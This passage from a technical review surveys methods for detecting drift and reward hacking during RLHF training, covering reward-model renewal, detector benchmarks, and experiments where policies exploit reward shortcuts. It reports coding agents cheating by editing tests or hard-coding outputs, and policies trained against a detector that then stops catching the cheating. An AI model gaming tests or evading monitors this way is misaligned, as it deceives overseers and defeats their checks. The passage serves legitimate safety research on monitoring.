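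Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the latest policy's parameters and earlier ones gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly didn't recover. An early alarm is valuable because a better reward model may not fix a policy that has already overoptimized.

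Ackermann and colleagues did continue from the latest policy and got good results. Their default KL penalty was 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, so their policies may have been in better condition at each renewal, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Restarting gives another reason to keep a detector's original reference, because the restarted policy at first writes the original kind of output.

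### Reward models that adapt continuously

Some methods update the reward model throughout training instead of in separate rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that feeds the policy's hidden states, its internal representation of the prompt and answer, into the reward model. After each policy update, the method retrains only this module and the final scoring layer, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

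The method updates the reward model without collecting new labels. For each prompt, it takes the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. A second part of the objective encourages larger gaps between scores.

The trained policies did well on outside benchmarks. In the summarization task, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6% with one training algorithm. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of labelled comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one experiment and to 78.6% in another.

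That test set was fixed, so its results are weak evidence of how well the reward model judged the policy's latest outputs. Training the reward model on its own rankings is also risky. If it overrates long answers, it will tend to rank the longer answer in each pair higher, and the update will strengthen the mistake. The policy's hidden states may add useful information, but they don't show which answer people would prefer.

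Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled text from one domain and unlabelled text from another. The model learns preferences from the labelled text. They also train a critic to identify which domain a text comes from, using the model's internal representation, and train the representation to make this difficult. They hope that whatever predicts preferences in the first domain will also do so in the second.

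Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% in preference transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in transfer from clean to noisy text. Transfer from short arguments to full essays was less successful, as the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labelled essays. All of these transfers were between fixed domains, so they don't show whether the method can follow a policy that changes at every update.

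This kind of training could also disable a novelty detector that uses the reward model's representation. If the reward model learns to represent old and new outputs alike, the detector can no longer distinguish them. The detector should therefore use a separate frozen model.

Checking a continuously changing reward model is also harder, because each check applies to only one version. The team can save a version at regular intervals and have people label pairs of the policy's current outputs each time. If the team keeps those pairs out of training, it can use them to test each later version, and rescoring them takes little compute. If agreement with the human labels falls, the reward model has become worse on outputs the team already checked. The team still needs new labels as the policy's outputs change.

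### A procedure for renewing the reference

No published experiment seems to have tested a complete renewal procedure, but the evidence above supports the following one. A team could use it after retraining the reward model, or when the policy has drifted beyond its allowance.

1. Save the current policy and reward model. Decide in advance how much agreement with people is enough and which groups of prompts to examine separately. The requirement should be a fixed number, such as 65%. If each renewal only has to come within three points of the last one, agreement can slide from 74% to 59% over five renewals.

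2. Sample pairs of current outputs at random for held-out prompts, and have people label them. Keep these pairs out of the reward model's training data. If the reward model agrees with people on 70% of 400 pairs, the 95% range is about 65.5% to 74.5%, just above the requirement. At three minutes per pair, the labelling takes 20 hours.

3. Extend the reference only for the groups that pass. Suppose agreement is 76% on 200 pairs of answers to factual questions and 55% on 200 pairs of advice. The average is 65.5%, but only the factual answers should join the reference. The team can include unlabelled answers from the same checkpoint and group, because the labelled pairs are a random sample of them. It should not just pick out the pairs that the reward model got right, since random guessing would get half of them right.

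4. Keep the original reference, and store each addition as a separate batch. Suppose the original outputs have a mean novelty score of 0, a later batch has a mean of 4, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Merging them in equal numbers gives a mean of 2. A policy with a mean of 2 would then look perfectly familiar to a detector that compares means, although it is two standard deviations from both checked policies. Measuring the distance to the nearest batch avoids this. The distance to the original outputs should stay on the chart as well, to show the total drift.

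5. Test a retrained reward model on the earlier batches, again with labels that it did not train on. Fitting it to current outputs can make it worse on old ones, which would matter if the team restarted the policy. A batch that fails this test no longer counts as checked, but the original outputs are still useful for measuring total drift.

6. Recalibrate the threshold. If the detector relies on the reward model's internal representation, retraining changes the novelty scores of every stored output, and the team has to compute them again. Adding a batch also shortens some distances and lengthens none, so the old threshold would raise fewer alarms. The team can set a new one by replaying saved outputs from healthy runs with the same renewal procedure. If it restarts a betting test after each of four renewals, it will run five tests in all. Raising each alarm at a wealth of 500 instead of 100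 keeps the total false-alarm risk at 1%.

7. Record the update number, the versions of the policy, reward model and anchor, the prompts and sampling settings, the agreement in each group, the outputs added, and both thresholds. Someone who later reviews the run can then tell whether a drop in the novelty reading came from the policy or from the new reference.

If the reward model fails the check in step 2, the reference should not change. The team can return to a checkpoint from before the problem began, add the newly labelled pairs to all the earlier training comparisons, and retrain the reward model. The next check then needs new pairs, because the model has been trained on these.

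## What detectors have caught in experiments

Few experiments have tested detectors on change that builds up slowly, and the most direct one used simulated robots, not language models. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) corrupted the observations of four robots with fully trained policies a little more at every step, and recorded how fast the corruption had to grow for a detector to raise an alarm.

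### Steady drift in four simulated robots

The robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) are standard test bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each one, Hong trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The detectors monitored its prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations.

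Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. Hong left the first 300 clean, then added an offset to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount, ε, at every step. With ε = 0.001, the offset reaches 0.7 by step 1,000. Hong tested 16 rates between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 episodes per condition.

Three families of detector compared the prediction error with its values during the clean steps:

- The first raised an alarm when a smoothed error stayed more than z standard deviations above its clean average for W steps in a row.
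- The second used the variance of the error within 50-step windows.
- The third compared unsmoothed errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the clean ones.

In all three families, the share of episodes with an alarm rose from low to nearly 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. The table shows where this rise occurred for the first family. The ranges in the table come from different choices of z and W.

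| Robot | World model's error on clean data | Drift rate at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |

Hong interprets this as the world model absorbing slower drift as normal variation, but episode length could be a simpler explanation. If a detector needs an offset of 1.4 to raise an alarm, then in 700 steps it will catch every drift faster than 0.002 per step and miss every slower one. In 7,000 steps, that cutoff would fall to 0.0002. Hong did not vary the length, so the experiment doesn't show that any drift is too slow to catch eventually. Because the world model and the clean steps form a fixed reference, a missed drift may just not have gone far enough yet.

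Larger world models did not help. For HalfCheetah, the error on clean data fell from 0.254 to 0.145 as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 units, but the boundary hardly moved. Hong points out that the first family measures error in standard deviations of the clean error, so a more accurate model reduces the signal and the noise together. Accuracy also predicted the boundary poorly across robots, since Hopper had the smallest error and the highest boundary. Detection depends on how strongly the score responds to drift compared with its normal variation, which a team can only learn by testing the detector on drift.

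Settings did not transfer well between robots either. Raising z from 2 to 4 multiplied the boundary by about 1.3 for HalfCheetah and 2.5 for Ant. A formula based on z and W explained 78% to 97% of the variation in the boundary for each robot separately, but only 45% for all four together. These results give some support for calibrating a threshold on runs that closely resemble the monitored run.

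In Walker2d, the detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes at the slowest drift rate, which Hong treats as practically no drift. CUSUM did worse, raising false alarms in more than 95% of drift-free episodes. Hong attributes CUSUM's false alarms to prediction errors whose level fluctuates even without drift, which violates its usual assumptions.

Hong also tested a periodic offset that swung between +ε and −ε every 100 steps. No detector caught it, even at ε = 0.5. Hong argues that positive and negative deviations cancel, but this seems doubtful because the prediction error is squared, so a deviation in either direction should raise it. The small size of the offset probably explains more. At ε = 0.01, steady drift reaches an offset of 7 by the end of the episode, while the periodic offset never exceeds 0.01. Only the largest periodic offsets were comparable to the steady ones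 that the detectors caught. A detection rate of zero is also hard to reconcile with the frequent false alarms on Walker2d. Periodic drift is probably less important in a training run, because token probabilities tend to move steadily in one direction.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any alarm. At ε = 0.05 it fell 25 steps after the drift began, on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. It fell in roughly half of the episodes even with almost no drift. A reward model could likewise stop working before a detector has enough evidence. But a late alarm is more useful in training than it is for Hopper, because the team can go back to a saved checkpoint.

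The main limitation is that Hong injected the drift into the observations of a policy that had stopped learning, so none of it came from training. All the drift was also corruption. The experiment therefore didn't include anything like a policy that changes a lot while improving, and it can't show how often a detector would raise an alarm in a healthy training run. The numerical boundaries don't carry over to language models, but their dependence on time, noise and the score's response to drift should, because it follows from how thresholds work.

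### The same fault, applied suddenly and gradually

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared sudden with gradual change, a comparison missing from Hong's experiment. They used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. From step 166 of each 500-step episode, they multiplied every change in the lander's state by a factor that either applied in full at once or grew to its full value over 200 steps. They ran 20 episodes of each version and compared eight detectors.

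Two detectors did best overall. One learns a model of how the lander moves and scores each step by the model's smallest prediction error over several samples. The other computes statistics such as slopes and variances over a moving window. In the table, AUROC compares scores after the fault's onset with scores from clean episodes at the same steps. If no alarm occurs, the delay counts as 334 steps, the rest of the episode.

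| Detector | Fault | AUROC | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion model | sudden | 0.927 | 297 |
| Motion model | gradual | 0.869 | 326 |
| Window statistics | sudden | 0.899 | 27 |
| Window statistics | gradual | 0.799 | 81 |

Both detectors did worse on the gradual fault. The fault is weak at the start of the ramp, which lowers the average and may explain the worse results even if slowness itself has no effect. The benchmark also reports the motion model's AUROC at five constant severities, from 0.608 for the mildest to 0.927 for the strongest. If the ramp ends at the strongest severity, averaging these results over the severities it passes through gives an expected AUROC of about 0.84. The measured value was slightly higher, so the slow onset apparently did not make a fault of a given size harder for this detector to recognize.

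Of the eight detectors, the motion model was the best at ranking the gradual fault above clean data, but it almost never raised an alarm in time. Its threshold was the highest score from held-out clean data, and most faulty steps scored below that. Setting a threshold at the highest peak from healthy training runs carries the same risk, because a single extreme run can push the threshold too high to catch slow drift. The effect should be smaller for batch averages, which vary less than scores for single steps.

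A short detection delay can also be misleading. When Mittag and colleagues delayed the lander's observations, the window statistics raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC was only 0.533. Since guessing would give 0.5, many of those alarms probably occurred because the statistics crossed the threshold by chance.

CUSUM was not the best detector of the gradual fault, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit that fault. Its average AUROC over all nine kinds of fault was 0.495. CUSUM accumulates a score over time, so it is useful only if that score responds to the fault.

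Scores had to be compared at the same step to show whether a detector worked. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when later steps were compared with earlier steps of the same episode. The same comparison gave 0.812 on clean episodes, so the score mostly reflected how far the episode had progressed. When the comparison was with clean episodes at the same steps, the average fell to 0.539. Novelty scores also rise during healthy training, so a fair test compares a bad run with healthy runs at the same update. Comparing early checkpoints with late ones would overstate a detector's accuracy in the same way.

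### Changes that no single step reveals

An earlier benchmark concerns changes that are invisible in any single step. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) added random noise to several simulated tasks from the start. At a random moment, they made each noise value depend on the value one or two steps before, while keeping the noise level the same. They compare this to a smudge on a camera lens, which causes a series of related errors instead of independent ones.

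The leading detector at the time, an earlier version of the motion model in OOD-RL-Bench, uses one step at a time. Its average AUROC was 0.51 on a pure noise signal, 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, extracts statistics from windows of ten steps and did best in 30 of 32 settings. On conventional faults, DEXTER was generally better when the faults were mild and the one-step detector was better when they were severe, so running both would make sense.

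They also combined each detector with CUSUM. On the pure noise signal, DEXTER with CUSUM raised an alarm after 20 or 28 steps on average, depending on the pattern, while the one-step detector with CUSUM raised none within 200 steps. They set the alarm level from the highest sums in held-out clean episodes, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes. But the true rate is probably higher, because the published procedure stops the sum from falling below zero during monitoring but not during calibration.

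These tests use sudden changes, so they do not test detection of slow drift. They do show that a detector can miss a change of any speed if its score does not depend on the feature that changed. For example, if a policy starts to give nearly the same answer to many different prompts, each answer may look ordinary, and only comparing the answers would reveal the change.

### Dating the onset of reward hacking

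The closest experiment to monitoring a real training run comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with rewards from a language model that graded answers by a written rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen shortcut, such as certain words, a polite closing, self-praise or a three-part format. They tested four shortcuts on both instruction following and health advice, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

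To locate the onset, they tracked the average bonus per answer and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the shortcut. They smoothed both series and found the first update at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, combining 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the bonus with 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% for the share. They used the most common result as the reference onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

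This definition is reproducible, but it doesn't require quality to fall. An average bonus of 0.08 means that the second judge found the shortcut in 16% of answers. The onset therefore marks when the policy began to use the shortcut regularly, which may be before the reward became a bad guide to quality.

The best detector was a language-model agent that could inspect any part of the log and run its own calculations. The table compares it with a fixed monitor, which used a language model to judge three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced updates.

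| Shortcut and task | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | none |
| Polite closings, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | none |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | none |

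The agent's estimates missed the reference onset by 20 updates on average, and most of that error came from the format run. General-purpose coding agents also found reward hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately, with average errors of 33 to 70 updates. In the worst case, one of them placed an onset at update 158 when the reference was 460.

The fixed monitor missed three of the six runs, and a second version that also had the reward scores missed the same three. Two of the fixed monitor's three alarms came before the onset, one of them by 146 updates. Early alarms count as false for a live monitor, so only one of the six runs counts as a detection by that standard. The fixed monitor's estimates were also unstable, typically varying by about 160 updates in repeated trials on the same runs, compared with about eight for the agent's.

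The agent worked from the finished log, so its accuracy doesn't show how soon it would have raised an alarm during training. In a development run with a different model, it had the whole log but compared mainly the first and last checkpoints, and it put the onset at update 631 when the reference was 116. The researchers scored the detectors only on the six runs with reward hacking and left out the other two, which could have served as healthy runs, so there is no false-alarm rate.

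The shortcuts spread at very different speeds. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the shortcut's share rose from 20% to 60% in 18 updates. In the format run, it took about 140 updates to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The researchers link the slow rise to the difficulty of the format, which the untrained policy could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts. The agent's estimate for the slow run fell within the reference range, so slow reward hacking can at least be found afterwards.

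Shortcuts also tended to take hold sooner if they appeared more often in good answers during the first 60 updates. This is a problem for a novelty detector, because these shortcuts are present from the start. Counting how often each shortcut appears would be more useful than looking for new kinds of answer.

### Warning signs before quality falls

Another approach is to compare answers to the same prompt at neighbouring checkpoints. Abahana (2026) did this in *When RLHF Fails* for policies about the size of GPT-2, using 64 prompts and two language models as judges of helpfulness. Abahana counts a transition between checkpoints as reward hacking if the reward model's score rises while the main judge's score falls. This happened in 127 of 1,920 transitions (6.6%), and in 14.5% of the transitions from PPO without a KL penalty.

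Abahana then tried to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. A logistic model reached an AUROC of 0.821 but a precision of only 0.167. In a test set of about 576 transitions with 38 cases, it caught 30 and raised about 150 false alarms. Reward hacking was rare, so even a fairly good ranking produced mostly false alarms. The training and test data were split randomly, so the same prompts and runs appeared in both, which probably made the prediction easier.

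KL divergence and the reward model's uncertainty contributed little to the prediction, with weights of −0.28 and −0.16, against 0.96 for the judge's previous score. Abahana measured uncertainty by scoring each answer several times with parts of the reward model randomly switched off. Taken literally, the negative weight on KL means that a policy further from its starting point was slightly less likely to hack the reward next. But the signs are unreliable because the measurements are correlated, and KL was among the most useful inputs to a second type of model. Still, the study does not support a simple rule that high KL or high uncertainty predicts a fall in quality.

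The strongest predictor may reflect noise in the scores. An answer that the judge happened to score too high will probably score lower next time, and one that the reward model scored too low will probably score higher. The fitted weights match this pattern, with a large positive weight on the judge's previous score and a negative weight on the reward model's.

Other figures also look like noise. For PPO without a KL penalty, both scores changed in 120 transitions. The reward model's score rose in 63 of these, and the judge's fell in 64. Both happened in 37 transitions, compared with about 34 expected if the two were unrelated.

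Abahana also found that average scores can hide failures on individual prompts. In three of 12 settings, reward hacking appeared for some prompts but never in the averages. Of the 64 prompts, 38 had at least two of the 127 failures, which is about as many as if the failures had been scattered at random. Keeping results for each prompt is still sensible, but a monitor should score each answer several times before treating a single drop in score as a failure.

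### A detector tested on mixtures

A graded test can show whether a detector responds to a small amount of bad behaviour. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of reward hacking, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the data.

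Wilhelm and colleagues' detector uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating text. A network called a sparse autoencoder first breaks these activations down into a smaller number of active features. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of reward hacking at each token, and the detector averages these estimates over the answer. The detector was trained only on the 0% and 100% models, so its training data included none of the mixtures.

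The average estimate rose with the share of hacking data in all three model families, though it levelled off for Qwen. The detector's decisions on individual answers were compared with GPT-4o's judgments using the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases caught.

| Hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
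| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The 5% row is the most encouraging for early warning because it suggests that a detector trained on extreme cases can work on mild ones. But F1 scores are hard to compare across rows because they depend on how common hacking is. If 80% of answers were hacked, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.89.

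This is still a fixed test. Each model was fine-tuned separately on a prepared mixture, without reinforcement learning, and the 10% model was not made by training the 5% model further. A policy in a real run could also reach a similar level of reward hacking by a different route, with different activations. Wilhelm and colleagues provide a good way to choose a detector before a run, but applying the detector to successive checkpoints would be a harder test.

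### Slow and sudden change compared

The results fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Slow change caught | Robot observations that drifted faster than the boundary; the gradual lander fault, with window statistics; the three-part format, by the agent working from the finished log |
| Slow change missed | Robot observations that drifted too slowly to cross the boundary within an episode; the gradual lander fault, with the motion model's threshold |
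| Sudden change caught | The lander fault applied at once; noise that changed its pattern at a single step, with DEXTER |
| Slow or sudden unclear | The fixed monitor's results under rubric rewards; the checkpoint transitions; the fine-tuned mixtures |

The fixed monitor's results are in the last group because they could mean that gradual reward hacking is easier to find, but could equally be due to the task. The monitor missed the three runs with the narrowest onset ranges (4, 6 and 11 updates), which all used the health task. It raised alarms in the other three, which had ranges of 14, 46 and 142 updates and all used instruction following. The sharp rise in the Mahalanobis outlier measure also belongs in this group, because steady drift past a cutoff can produce the same curve.

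No experiment on language models meets the requirements of the drifting test described earlier, so the clear cases of slow and sudden change come almost entirely from simulated machines.

### Detectors used as training signals

In most of these experiments, the detector had no effect on the policy. A team can also subtract the detector's score from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid flagged outputs. In ordinary training, a policy may by chance start producing bad outputs that the detector misses. When the score is part of the reward, every update favours changes that lower the score, including those that leave the bad behaviour in place.

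Abahana subtracted the reward model's uncertainty from the reward. The share of reward-hacking transitions fell from 14.5% to about 11%, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested much stronger pressure. An 8-billion-parameter coding agent earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. It could get there by solving the problem or by cheating, for instance by changing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. The reward became

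R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty weight, λ, has to be large enough that cheating earns less than honest failure. With λ = 0.5, a cheating solution that gets the maximum detector score still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns about 0. With λ = 2, the same cheating solution earns −1. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats. A penalty based on a detector that reads the agent's activations reduced this to between 1% and 5% with λ of 2 or 10, but made almost no difference over the first 120 updates with λ = 0.5.

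A detector that relied on the wording of the final files was very accurate at first, but after prolonged training against it, its ranking was far worse than guessing. By then, cheating had become common again among passing solutions. An activation-based detector that wasn't used in that run's training still caught nearly all of the cheating. Activation-based detectors also stayed accurate when they supplied the penalty, as did a detector based on a broader set of code features. Training against a detector therefore doesn't always make it inaccurate, but accuracy before training didn't predict whether it would.

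When a detector's score is used as a penalty in the reward, the greatest danger for monitoring is that the score can look better as the detector fails. A falling score could mean that the policy has stopped cheating or that the detector no longer detects it, and only outside evidence can show which. The team should therefore keep a second detector, based on different features, out of the reward and have people check a random sample of outputs. Thresholds set on healthy runs without the penalty may also no longer apply, because the penalty changes how the scores move.

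Retraining the detector on the policy's latest outputs may not be enough. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and their evaluators often develop the same blind spots when they adapt to each other.

What a detector catches also depends on how its training data is labelled. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained on all attempts to cheat with detectors trained only on successful ones. When the agent could edit the tests, the detectors trained only on successes often scored failed attempts lower than honest work, because failed attempts were negative examples in their training data. A policy that is just starting to cheat may fail often, so such a detector could miss the early part of the drift, when a warning would be most useful.

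The runs lasted 120 to 360 updates, and the penalty was the only source of optimization pressure against the detectors. Longer training could still expose weaknesses in the detectors that kept working in these runs.
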